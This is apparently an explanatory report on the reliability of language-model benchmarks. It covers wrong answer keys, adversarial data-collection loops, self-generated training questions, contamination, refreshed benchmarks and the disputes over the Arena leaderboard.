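How often answer keys are wrong depends on the subject. Among the Humanity's Last Exam questions that failed their first check, Zhai and colleagues could show that 36.8% of the mathematics answers were wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they could confirm fewer than 30% of the answers, but most of the rest were uncertain rather than clearly wrong.

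Builders can accept several answers to a question. Chandra and colleagues did this for two problems whose wording left a convention open, accepting every convention that appeared in their test runs. This is fair to the models they tested, but a later model that chose another legitimate convention would be marked wrong. It's safer to state the convention in the question. The physicists in the audit described above made similar repairs to 29 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, adding missing conditions or correcting solutions.

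A builder can keep the whole distribution of human answers when people disagree about meaning or judgment. Suppose 60% of people say that one sentence follows from another and 40% say it doesn't. With a majority key, a model that is completely certain of "yes" gets full marks. If the model instead has to predict the split, the builder can measure its error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual percentages. A prediction of 70% yes and 30% no is then off by 10 points, and a prediction of 100% yes is off by 40.

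This takes many more labels. With only five annotators, an estimated share of 60% has a standard error of 22 percentage points, so the distribution is nearly useless for a single item. Reducing the standard error to 5 points takes about 96 annotators. The method suits short everyday questions that many people can answer, but is impractical for questions that only a handful of specialists understand.

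The third option is to remove disputed items, which takes little effort and makes scores easier to interpret but narrows the benchmark's scope. Removing every uncertain item from Humanity's Last Exam would cut the humanities and engineering far more than mathematics. The remaining items would be a good test of questions with provable answers, and builders should describe the benchmark that way. Zhai and colleagues instead label the uncertain items and say what kind of expert could resolve each one, so users can report scores with and without them.

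### Letting models find the errors

Models are now often the cheapest way to find a wrong key. One sign of a wrong key is that strong models fail an item and weak models pass it, since better models usually do better on a sound item. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this pattern to flag items in several benchmarks. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. For *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, an expert checked the 50 most suspicious items in each benchmark and confirmed serious flaws in up to 84% of them.

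An item with a real trap can also produce the same pattern, so a builder who deletes every flagged item will lose some good ones. Land also found that builders copy old datasets into new benchmarks along with their errors, so corrections to the originals often don't reach the copies.

The more direct method is to recheck the items on which a strong model disagrees with the answer key. This can favour that model even if every correction is right. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, 50 of which have wrong keys. Models A and B each get 931 of the other 950 items right. On the 50 items with wrong keys, each model gives the true answer 40 times and matches the wrong key 10 times, but the 10 items are different for each model. The models are equally good, and both score 94.1%.

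Now experts review only the items that A failed. They find and correct 40 wrong keys, all on items that A had answered correctly. The 10 wrong keys that A matched remain, because A's answers to those items were marked correct. A's score rises to 98.1%. B gains credit on 30 of the 40 corrected items but loses it on the other 10, where it had matched the wrong key. It also still gets no credit for its correct answers to the 10 items whose keys remain wrong. Its score is 96.1%, so A now has a two-point lead that comes entirely from the choice of which items to review. If the experts had also checked B's failures, both models would have scored 97.1%.

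In the physics audit, the reviewers of four of the six benchmarks checked only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every time. On one of these, PHYBench, that model went from last of three to first:

| Model | PHYBench, original | PHYBench, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 89.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39.5% | 87.6% |

Most of this change is fair, because it comes from regrading all three models with a better grader. PHYBench's automatic grader gave no credit for some answers that were algebraically identical to the key, such as P/(3√6) in place of √6P/18. But the auditors chose the 13 excluded questions only from those GPT-5.6-Sol failed, which biases the comparison in its favor. Its final lead over Gemini is 0.3 points on 87 questions, which would be far too small to show that it is better even without this bias.

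Developers who correct a benchmark also have an interest in the results, but there is little sign so far that this has affected them. Zhai and colleagues' corrections raised the scores of the seven models they reported by 7.8 to 11.5 points, and Qwen3-Max's gain of 8.2 points was near the low end. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, yet a competitor's model led the corrected version at its release.

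Builders can avoid most of the bias by testing several models from different developers and reviewing the items that any of them fails. They should also review a random sample of the items on which all the models agree with the key, since that is the only way to estimate how many shared errors remain. Reviewers should work out the answer before they see the model's, because a fluent argument for a wrong answer can be persuasive. OpenAI's engineers followed this order in the SWE-Bench Pro audit and classed more tasks as broken than the agents did.

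## Do repeated rounds of collecting model failures keep helping?

Repeated rounds can keep helping as long as faulty items don't build up among the collected failures and the data still covers what the model already does well. One proof shows that three rounds reduce errors when training is good enough, and another shows that further rounds may add little. In some experiments the gains stopped after about three rounds, while in others they only began around then.

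In each round, developers train a model, people or other models find items it gets wrong, and the developers add those items to the data and train again. ANLI went through three rounds, and Kiela and colleagues designed Dynabench so that the rounds could continue indefinitely.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, describe the hope that models trained on harder items will rely less on superficial patterns. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suggest that repeated rounds could help because writers have to think of new kinds of failure once a model has learned from its old ones. Ideally, enough rounds would cover most of what the task involves. Bowman and Dahl feared that focusing on failures would instead reduce coverage of the rest of the task.

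### A mathematical version of the loop

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) assumes a fixed population of items that matter, and some possible model that answers all of them correctly. But in practice each new model can get up to a share ε (epsilon) of its training data wrong. With ε = 0.1, it is right on at least 90% of that data, but the other 10% could include every item whose answer depends on the word "not".

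The theory also makes other assumptions that favor the loop, namely that datasets are infinitely large and that people can find all of a model's failures.

After each round, the next dataset mixes the original data with each earlier model's failures, giving each source equal weight. The third model, for example, trains on one third original data and one third failures from each of the first two models. At the end, all the models vote on each item.

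If training is perfect (ε = 0), three models are enough for a majority vote to be correct on every item. The first model may still fail on items that the original data left out. Those failures go into the second dataset, so the second model gets all of them right. The third model is correct on every item that either of the first two got wrong. No two models therefore fail on the same item, so at least two of the three are correct on each one.

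Imperfectly trained models can share errors, but only to a limited extent. If the original data match the population and each model fails on at most a fraction ε = 0.1 of its own dataset, the first model fails on at most 10% of all items. These failures make up half of the second dataset, so the second model can fail on at most 20% of them. The two models therefore share errors on at most 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of all items, or 2ε² in general. The same reasoning gives limits of 3ε² for the first and third models and 6ε² for the second and third. The vote fails only where at least two models fail, so its error rate is at most the sum of these limits, 11ε².

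Shirali and colleagues also analyse a two-level design. It treats the vote of three models as a single, better model, collects that vote's failures, and runs the three-round loop again on data that include them. After a third run, the design combines the three votes in a final vote. This reduces the error to the order of ε³, but requires training nine models one after another.

| Design | Models trained | Error at ε = 0.1, ignoring constants | Proven limit at ε = 0.1 | Proven limit at ε = 0.01 |
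|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Three rounds and a vote | 3 | 1% | 11% | 0.11% |
| Two-level design | 9 | 0.1% | 54% | 0.05% |

Because of the constants, the proven limit for three rounds is worse than the limit for a single model at ε = 0.1, and the two-level design has the better guarantee only when ε is below about 2%. The three-round limit is looser than necessary, though, because it counts the permitted errors of the second and third models twice. Counting them once lowers the limit to 6ε², or 6% at ε = 0.1.

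### How models forget earlier rounds

Further rounds are not guaranteed to reduce the error below the order of ε². Shirali and colleagues prove this by constructing a case in which the error stops falling at that level.

Suppose there are 800 equally common items, and every model gets the same one wrong. Each of the first 20 models also fails 19 others, with no overlap between models, so the shared item makes up 5% of every set of failures. A later model trained on these failures can miss that item and get all the others right. Its error rate on the training data is then about 5%, well within the permitted 10%. Training therefore never forces a model to learn the item, even though it appears in every round.

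The 21st model trains on data that include 20 sets of failures, each with less than 5% of the weight. It can fail the entire first set again, miss the stubborn item everywhere else, and still make errors on only about 9.4% of its data. Later models can keep repeating old failures in turn, and no vote will ever get the stubborn item right.

In the worst case, this leaves a permanent error of ε²/8, or 0.125%. That is below the 6% guaranteed after three rounds, so later rounds could still cut the error by a factor of nearly 50 without contradicting the theorem.

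The barrier also depends on how the loop uses the failures. In an appendix, Shirali and colleagues consider a method related to boosting. It adds each new model to a weighted vote and reweights every item by how badly the vote does on it. At ε = 0.1, the method guarantees an error below 1% after 15 rounds, and the error keeps falling after that. But it requires reweighting the entire population of items, which nobody can do for a language task.

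### Label noise

Wrong answer keys are a more serious problem for the loop. Suppose that 5% of items have random yes-or-no labels and that each model comes within 1% of the best possible accuracy. Nothing predicts the random labels, so the first model will fail half of those items, or 2.5% of the total. It will also fail some of the other items, but these failures will be at most 1% of the total. Randomly labelled items will therefore make up at least 71% of its failures and, after the mixing step, at least 38% of the second dataset, up from 5% of the first.

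Shirali and colleagues prove that when the share of random labels is larger than ε, the data stay concentrated on the randomly labeled items for a number of rounds proportional to the ratio of that share to ε. Better training makes ε smaller, so it prolongs the problem. As with adversarial filters, people have to check the failures before adding them to the data.

### Experiments with simulated and human writers

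Shirali and colleagues first tested the theory without human writers, using SNLI and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a small network on each dataset and kept only the items it got right, which guaranteed that a perfect solution existed. They then trained new networks in sequence, giving extra weight to earlier failures, in 100 runs on CIFAR-10 and 50 on SNLI. On both datasets, the error of the networks' vote levelled off above zero.

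The worst runs tended to resemble the forgetting example, with early models making errors on the same core of items. A measure of this resemblance correlated with the final error at 0.46 on CIFAR-10 and 0.68 on SNLI. The error at round 4 on CIFAR-10 barely predicted the error at round 25. Shirali and colleagues infer from the nearly constant spread between runs that good and bad runs stay that way, but the spread can stay the same while runs change places. The networks had at most 120,000 parameters, so the simulations show that the barrier can occur in practice but not how often it would occur with large models.

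Kaushik and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 984 crowdworkers, 741 of whom wrote questions about short Wikipedia passages. Some tried to fool the model BERT, some tried to fool the model ELECTRA, and the rest wrote questions with no model involved. Workers earned a bonus for each question that fooled the model. The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each source.

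Training on the questions that had fooled BERT helped on other adversarial tests. RoBERTa scored between 6 and 9 points higher on the three parts of AdversarialQA than it did after training on ordinary questions. But on nine of 12 datasets from other sources, BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions. The table shows three of these nine, with the percentage of answers that matched the key exactly.

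| BERT's training questions | BioASQ (biomedicine) | SQuAD (Wikipedia) | TriviaQA (trivia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that fooled BERT | 23.5 | 42.6 | 16.1 |
| Written to fool BERT, successful or not | 30.3 | 51.9 | 24.7 |
| Ordinary | 35.1 | 56.4 | 28.6 |

Discarding the unsuccessful attempts made the training data worse and less varied. In the development sets, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT, probably because BERT was already good at questions about dates. Bowman and Dahl had predicted this loss of coverage.

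However, the experiment had only one round, and its main comparison left out the original data, which the theory's mixing step always keeps. When Kaushik and colleagues added the new questions to 23,100 original ones, the disadvantage of adversarial questions shrank but didn't disappear.

Wallace and colleagues ran 20 rounds of data collection, far more than earlier studies. To make this affordable, they used only ten paragraphs from old books and asked crowdworkers to write statements that did or didn't follow from those paragraphs. One group worked without a model, one tried to fool a model that never changed, and one tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements per round. Other workers checked the labels, and the researchers kept only statements with strong agreement.

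The test consisted of nearly 1,000 statements that experts had written about the same paragraphs without trying to fool any model. For the first four rounds, ordinary data gave the best results. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the updated loop scored 84.4% and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data. People scored 93.2%. The updated loop's data contained fewer verified statements (6,911 against 7,684), although each cost about twice as much.

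Some of the benefit was specific to the model that the writers had tried to fool. When Wallace and colleagues trained a different model, ALBERT, on the same data, it scored 85.8% with data from the updated loop, only 2.7 points above its 83.1% with ordinary data. On two outside tests of language inference, none of the three kinds of data gave a clear advantage.

The timing looks like the reverse of the theory, which guarantees gains only in the first three rounds. But the theory ignores the size of the datasets, and a few hundred odd, difficult statements are probably harder to learn from than a few hundred ordinary ones. Wallace and colleagues also tested single models rather than a vote among several. Their result shows that the worst case needn't happen within 20 rounds, at least on ten paragraphs with carefully checked labels. In line with the theory, ordinary data soon stopped helping,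 and gains from the loop were also levelling off by round 20, with accuracy still well below human level.

The theory is also compatible with the lack of improvement on outside tests. Its guarantee covers only the population from which people collect the failures, and the guarantee weakens as the original data diverge from that population.

### What still applies to current benchmarks

The theorems concern models that train on the collected failures. Developers now mostly test large models on benchmarks whose items are supposed to stay out of the training data, so neither the three-round guarantee nor the barrier applies to these benchmarks. If evaluators keep the old rounds in the test, as Kiela and colleagues recommend, a model that has lost an old skill will fail those rounds.

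Averaging can still hide such a loss. If a benchmark weights 20 rounds equally, a model can fail one completely and still score 95%, so builders should report each round separately.

The findings on label noise and lost coverage apply almost unchanged to benchmarks, because both problems come from collecting failures rather than from training on them. Kaushik's writers would have written just as few questions about dates for a test. The 26% reduction in errors is evidence about training data, and doesn't show that the items would rank models correctly.

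### When models write the items

The theory may be more relevant to a newer kind of training, in which models write the questions instead of people. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Zero, a system that trains two copies of one model together. One copy writes mathematics questions and earns the highest reward when the other copy's repeated answers to a question agree only half the time. The second copy then trains on the questions, treating its own most common answer to each as correct.

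R-Zero started with a small Qwen model that averaged 46.2% on seven mathematics benchmarks. Its average rose to 49.1% in the third round, then fell to 34.6% by the tenth. The share of valid questions dropped from 76.5% to 39.5% in five rounds. A filter that kept questions on which the answers partly disagreed lowered that share further, to 27.6%, because impossible questions also produce disagreement. The questions also became repetitive, with three types making up 59.5% of a sample from round five.

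To test whether invalid questions caused some of the damage, Li and colleagues trained the model on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and then on the same set with those 507 repaired. The average score was 46.5% after training on the original set and 49.9% after training on the repaired one.

Their own system, R-Quest, teaches the solver to reject invalid questions and penalises repetition. It reached its best score, 51.9%, in round ten. Without the validity check it eventually collapsed, while without the repetition penalty it declined only mildly. At the start, however, R-Quest relied on another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to label the examples that taught the solver which questions were invalid.

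Other systems show some of the same problems. In *Learning What to Practice* (2026), the model trained without guidance also peaked in round three, while a version that kept a record of the model's errors peaked in round five. The accuracy of the unguided model's majority answers fell from 83% to 65% over five rounds. In *VisPlay* (2025), which applies the idea to questions about images, the estimated accuracy of such answers fell from 72% to 61%. The model still kept improving over the rounds tested, so training can evidently work for a while despite some noise in the answers.

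The two peaks in round three probably match the three-round theorem by coincidence. That theorem concerns a vote among models trained on correctly labelled failures. These systems train a single solver on unchecked answers, so the theorem on label noise fits them better.

Models can also write tests for each other without being trained on the results. In Chen, Tu and colleagues' *LivingArena* (2026), ten models took turns questioning one another over 3,600 rounds. The questioner saw how its opponent had done so far and supplied a new question, an answer and a way to verify it. The opponent saw the question only if three other models all accepted it. These reviewers rejected 8% to 30% of questions, depending on which model wrote them, often because the working contradicted the stated answer.

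The weaknesses the questioners found were fairly persistent. When a model had already failed in a subject area, it failed 18.3% of later questions in that area from a different questioner, compared with 3.6% when it had no earlier failure there. Part of this gap may reflect overall ability, since weak models fail more often in every area and so account for more of the earlier failures. The format resembles the competitions that Bowman and Dahl proposed, because each model faces questions aimed at its own weaknesses.

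Automatically written problems can lower a model's scores. *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis* (2026) describes a system that looks for the concepts behind a model's failures and writes new problems about them. Llama 3.3 70B, the model it targeted, scored as low as 45% on these problems, compared with 77% on the original MATH benchmark. This drop shows a weakness in the model only to the extent that the new problems are sound.

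The model that is best at solving benchmark problems isn't necessarily the best at writing them. *BenchBench* (Zheng, 2026) found a correlation of only about 0.37 between models' skill at designing benchmarks and at answering them. Test sets with more invalid items also tended to separate models less well, with a correlation of −0.62. In LivingArena, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 91.3% of the accepted questions correctly but had the highest share of its own questions rejected.

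## What does refreshing a benchmark fix, and what does it cost?

Refreshing a benchmark means replacing or adding items on a schedule, usually using newly published material. This removes most of the advantage that models gain from training on the old items. But scores from two releases come from different questions, so a higher score on the later one may mean a better model or an easier test.

### How contamination raises scores

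In the simplest case, the training data contains a test question with its answer, and the model repeats the answer. Developers try to remove such copies, but filters that look for matching text miss reworded ones. Training on many similar problems can also raise a model's score. A developer can fit a model to a benchmark without training on it, by releasing whichever of several versions scores best.

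Suppose a model can solve a share a of the items unaided. A share c of the items has leaked, and the model recalls the answers to a share r of the leaked items that it couldn't otherwise solve. Its score is:

score = a + c × r × (1 − a)

If half the items have leaked and the model recalls the answers to half of the leaked items it would otherwise get wrong, a true score of 60% rises to 70%, while a true score of 95% rises only to 96.3%. The same leak therefore inflates scores most on benchmarks that models still find hard.

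Contamination grows as a benchmark ages because each new model trains on a later copy of the web, after people have posted solutions and copied the items into other datasets. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of Codeforces, a programming contest site. Models did better on older problems that appeared more often on GitHub, and their performance fell sharply on problems published after their training data ended. Some benchmarks also start with old material. Of the benchmarks reviewed in *Measuring what Matters*, 38.2% reused data from earlier benchmarks or human exams.

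Coding agents can also find answers during the test. Jiang, Lo and Liu (2025) point out in *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* that an agent with access to the internet or a project's full history could look up the real fix. Evaluators can prevent this by isolating the agent, but the model may still have learned the fix in training.

### Adding new material

LiveBench has about 1,000 questions in six categories, including mathematics, coding and data analysis. Many come from recent competitions, news articles and papers. Each monthly update replaces a sixth of the questions on average, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks. White and colleagues keep the newest questions private for a month.

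*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) keeps old problems and labels each with its publication date. It contains 511 problems that three programming contest sites published between May 2023 and May 2024. To avoid contamination, an evaluator counts only the problems published after the model's training data ends.

Some scores dropped sharply on later problems. A DeepSeek base model solved about 60% of the May 2023 problems from one site, LeetCode, and almost none of those from September, the month DeepSeek released its models. Each month has only about 18 LeetCode problems, but this drop is far too large to be chance. GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Claude 3 showed no comparable drop over the same months, so the problems hadn't simply become harder. Scores on AtCoder, another of the sites, were fairly stable for all models, which suggests that the leak mainly involved LeetCode.

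Smaller drops are less certain. Mistral's Codestral model scored 36.5% on problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones. If the 511 problems were spread evenly over the period, the standard error of that 8.2-point drop could be as high as 4.5 points, so the evidence is borderline.

Jain and colleagues also found signs that some models had specialised in an older style of test. A small DeepSeek model scored 59.8% on an extended version of HumanEval, a popular set of short programming tasks, but only 26.3% on LiveCodeBench's easy problems. Many other models scored about the same on both.

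Several projects do the same for SWE-bench, whose items are real software issues. The hardest part is building an environment in which each repository's code will run. Jiang and colleagues describe how LiveSWEBench and SWE-MERA collect new issues with hand-designed pipelines, while SWE-bench-Live uses an agent that sets up the environment by reading the documentation, running commands and fixing what fails. New issues are needed because models can name the file that contains a bug from the issue description alone. However, one study found that 32.67% of SWE-bench descriptions already contained the solution, and a live version that collects issues in the same way will probably include more such descriptions.

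*LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to medicine, with 6,605 questions on 1,407 cases drawn from recent case reports. The plan is to replace the whole set every January and July. A model gets credit for a case only if it answers every question about it correctly. In a pilot study, GPT-5 scored up to 45.0% on cases published before its training cutoff and nearly 10 points less on later ones. Part of this gap may come from GPT-5 having seen the earlier cases in training, and part from later cases involving medical knowledge that didn't exist when it was trained. A doctor who had read nothing since the cutoff might also do worse on the later cases.

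### Leakage or harder questions?

A model may score lower on new items because the old ones leaked or because the new ones are harder. An evaluator can estimate the difference in difficulty with a reference model whose training data ended before either set appeared. Suppose a model scores 70% on the old items and 60% on the new ones, while the reference model scores 50% and 44%. About six points of the model's ten-point drop then come from difficulty, and the other four may come from leakage. This estimate is rough because the same change in difficulty affects strong and weak models differently.

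In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested whether models had memorised GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems published in 2021. They hired people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, and controlled difficulty unusually carefully by matching the new problems to the originals on the number of steps and the size of the answers.

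They then checked in three ways whether the new problems matched GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems. Two models that predate GSM8K did about equally well on both sets, but this shows little because the models are very weak at such problems.

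Some models did up to 8 points worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and most models in the Phi and Mistral families did at least somewhat worse. The leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. The affected models could still solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but answered more than half of GSM1k correctly.

Memorisation explains only part of the gap. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest gaps assigned the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it learned about the solutions indirectly, from a second model that graded its reasoning during training. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data but showed almost no gap.

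Writing new problems by hand is slow. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and changed the names and numbers to generate 50 versions of each, which gave them 50 tests of 100 problems. Of 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than the centre of their range on the new versions, which could be a sign of contamination. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o.

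Mirzadeh and colleagues also stress how much scores varied between versions. One model's best and worst scores on the 50 tests differed by more than 12 points, and another's by about 15. But at an accuracy of 80%, scores on 50 tests of 100 independent questions would typically span about 18 points by chance alone. The size of the spread therefore adds little to the more important finding that changing a number can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

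*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reanalysed the drop with a statistical model that allows for differences between questions, and found it significant for only 8 of 20 models. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the numbers in a similar range. The larger numbers explained some or all of the decline in several cases. The templates therefore provide weaker evidence of contamination than GSM1k does.

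These results suggest that leakage matters little when strong models take easy tests. It can still matter on harder ones, and may explain part of GPT-5's gap on LiveClin. The signs of contamination that OpenAI found on SWE-bench Verified may be another example. Neither result shows how large the effect is for the leading models of late 2026.

### Hidden tests and future events

A builder can also keep test questions or answers secret. GLUE's builders withheld some of the answers. Zhang and colleagues published only about 50 of the GSM1k problems and promised to release the rest when three open models with different origins reached 95% or in June 2025, whichever came first. This let outsiders check the problems eventually, but not while the results were most useful.

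A test can't be kept fully secret when the model runs on its developer's computers, because the evaluator has to send the questions there. Zhang and colleagues thought developers were unlikely to train on the GSM1k questions, but kept back a few extra problems in case any did. A model that did well on GSM1k but badly on the extra problems would be suspect. Hidden tests also depend on trust in whoever holds them, and outsiders can't check the answer keys for errors.

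Questions about future events offer stronger protection against contamination. If an evaluator asks in March whether a central bank will cut interest rates in April, no training data can contain the answer. But the evaluator has to wait for the result. A good forecast can still turn out wrong, so the test also needs many questions, and these provide less information if many of them depend on the same few events. Evaluators can't fairly reuse the test on a later model because its training data may include the results.

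### Comparing 60 on one release with 66 on the next

Suppose model A scores 60% on a benchmark's first release and a later model B scores 66% on the second, with 1,000 items in each release. B may be better, the second release may be easier, or both may be true.

Shared items, which psychologists call anchors, can distinguish between these explanations. Suppose the two releases share 200 items that are, on average, as hard as the rest of the first release, and A scores 60% on them. The table shows three possible results for B, each with an overall score of 66%.

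| B on the 200 shared items | B on the 800 new items | What the shared items suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67.5% | B is no better than A, and the new items are easier |
| 66% | 66% | B is better, and the new items are equally hard |
| 75% | 63.8% | B is much better, and the new items are harder |

The comparison works only if B hasn't seen the shared items, but they have been public the longest. Suppose B is no better than A and would have got 120 of the 200 shared items right, but has memorized the answers to another 30. It then scores 75% on them, as in the bottom row. The evaluator would conclude that B is much better and the new items are harder, when B is no better and the new items are slightly easier. If this happens at every release, the errors add up to a false trend.

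The difference between the two headline scores could also be due to chance. If pairing helps as much as it did in Kotawala's median case, a comparison on 200 shared items has a standard error of about 3.3 points. Its 95% interval then extends 6.5 points either way, which is more than that difference.

*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) explains how item response theory can use anchors by holding their difficulty and discrimination constant from one release to the next. It cites Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models as a case where this wasn't done. The first and second versions used mostly different tests, so their scores aren't comparable, although some BIG-bench tasks appeared in both and could have linked them.

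Where possible, it is better to run model A on the new items. Neither model has seen them, so leaked anchors no longer matter. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses the same idea to link different subsets of a benchmark, and notes that it suits language models better than people, who can rarely answer every question.

White and colleagues found that the average score of models tested on every LiveBench release fell by about 1.2% between the original questions and the second update. Since the models were the same, the new questions must have been harder or less contaminated. They also report a rank correlation above 0.997 between successive releases. This is weak evidence that new questions rank models the same way, because most of the questions were unchanged. The first update only added 90 questions, and the second replaced 132 out of 1,000.

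LiveClin illustrates how difficulty can change when the whole set is new. Compared with their scores on cases from the first half of 2025, all nine models that Wang and colleagues tracked scored 1.3 or 1.4 points higher on July's cases and 1.2 to 1.4 points lower on August's. These shared shifts suggest that July's cases were easier and August's harder. The shifts are oddly uniform, though, for models with scores from 9% to 36%, since chance alone should have produced more variation.

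A new release can also change a benchmark's scale, so that the same improvement produces a larger gain in score. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) compared two versions of a test by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. For the seven systems tested on both, one doubling of task length on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). Joining the two sets of results without a correction would therefore make progress look faster after the switch. The paper recommends deciding in advance which models or items the two versions will share, and choosing them from several model families and the full range of earlier scores.

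### The Arena leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, avoids fixed questions altogether. A user enters any prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The leaderboard turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which each model i has a strength π:

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

On Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the time. The method can compare models that were never matched directly, as long as they have opponents in common.

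In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these contests, covering 243 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to receive too few contests. The researchers found that some developers tested many private variants and published only one score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

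The best score among several variants of a model is too high on average, even if the variants are equally good. Singh and colleagues simulated this effect and reported large but inconsistent gains, about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and 50 points for 20 in another. They also entered the same Cohere model under two names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between.

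Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation and that the real effect was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. It added that the two Cohere scores were within each other's margin of error, and that the bias disappears as new votes come in. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high. But the Cohere result illustrates the bias even if the gap between the scores is only noise, because a developer who can hide the lower score benefits from that noise until enough new votes arrive.

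Variants can also differ in ways that more votes won't cancel out. In the technical note *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. This is reasonable if the best model on Arena is also the best for other purposes. But the version of Llama 4 that Meta entered was customised to appeal to human voters and was not the model it released. Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement reproduced by the programmer Willison (2025), and then changed its rules.

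The second dispute was over access to data. Every contest gives a developer new prompts from real users, and Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. Models with downloadable weights together received 38.6%, including the 8.9% of all data that went to fully open-source models. Arena objected that open models had received 40.9%, but the 8.8% figure it was disputing left out models such as Llama. When both sides count the same models, their estimates are close, at 38.6% and 40.9%. Arena also says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience.

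These prompts could help a developer prepare, because users send some of the same prompts again. In the data Cohere received, 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts appeared again word for word in January. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts for which another model grades the answers.

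| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model became much better at Arena-style prompts but did not improve on MMLU. Arena rightly points out that ArenaHard has no human voters, so the gain on the live leaderboard may differ in size. The experiment still shows that developers can fit a model to a test even when new prompts are continuously added.

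Arena has its own version of the linking problem. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. The prompts also changed over the life of the benchmark, and the share in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A retired model's score reflects the old prompts, but it still affects the scores of models that competed against it. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the order of the other three.

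Arena promised to let every developer test multiple variants, mark retired models clearly and label some scores provisional. The label applies when a developer has tested more than 10 variants at once, and stays until the released model has 2,000 new votes. These changes deal with most of the bias from luck, but they don't require developers to publish the scores of rejected variants, which Singh and colleagues had asked for. Willison had already criticised Arena's first reply for avoiding this point. He argued that hiding scores encourages developers to game the leaderboard and obscures useful evidence of how well they are building models.

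### Upkeep and lost results

Wang and colleagues estimate that each LiveClin update takes 11.3 days and costs $53,500, including $45,000 for quality checks, mainly by doctors. White and colleagues keep LiveBench affordable by generating many questions automatically and limiting the leaderboard to 40 to 50 models. That limit also removes some older models that could link one release to the next.

Spending less on checking makes benchmark items worse. In a trial for LiveClin, doctors accepted 84.5% of the questions written by one AI agent alone, 93.0% of those written with a second agent criticising the drafts, and 98.4% of those that a third agent then approved. The doctors' own questions did no better than the two-agent version, with 92.5% accepted, and cost about 20 times as much. Automation can therefore work well, but users have years to find the remaining errors in a fixed benchmark and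 must start again with each release of a refreshed one.

New releases are also small. A sixth of LiveBench is about 167 questions, which can reliably separate two models only if their scores are about 10 points apart. LiveCodeBench loses problems when a comparison includes a model with a later training cutoff, because only problems published after the latest cutoff are safe to use for every model. Starting in September 2023 to accommodate DeepSeek left 349 of the 511 problems.

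Refreshing a benchmark makes old results hard to reproduce. A researcher can run a new model on an old release, but by then its questions are public, so the score is suspect. Running the old model on the new release works only while someone still provides that model. With Arena, nobody can repeat the original votes.

Jiang and colleagues recommend fixed benchmarks for comparing methods under stable conditions and refreshed ones for testing the latest models. A builder who wants to measure progress over time needs to combine the two approaches by including the same secret set of items in every release and rerunning a few older models on each release for as long as those models remain available.

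## Why do benchmarks stop telling models apart?

A benchmark stops telling the best models apart when the differences between them are too small for its items to measure. *The Benchmark Ceiling* describes how, once models have mastered the easy items, their ranking depends on a shrinking share of the test. But models can also tie long before they have solved most of the items.

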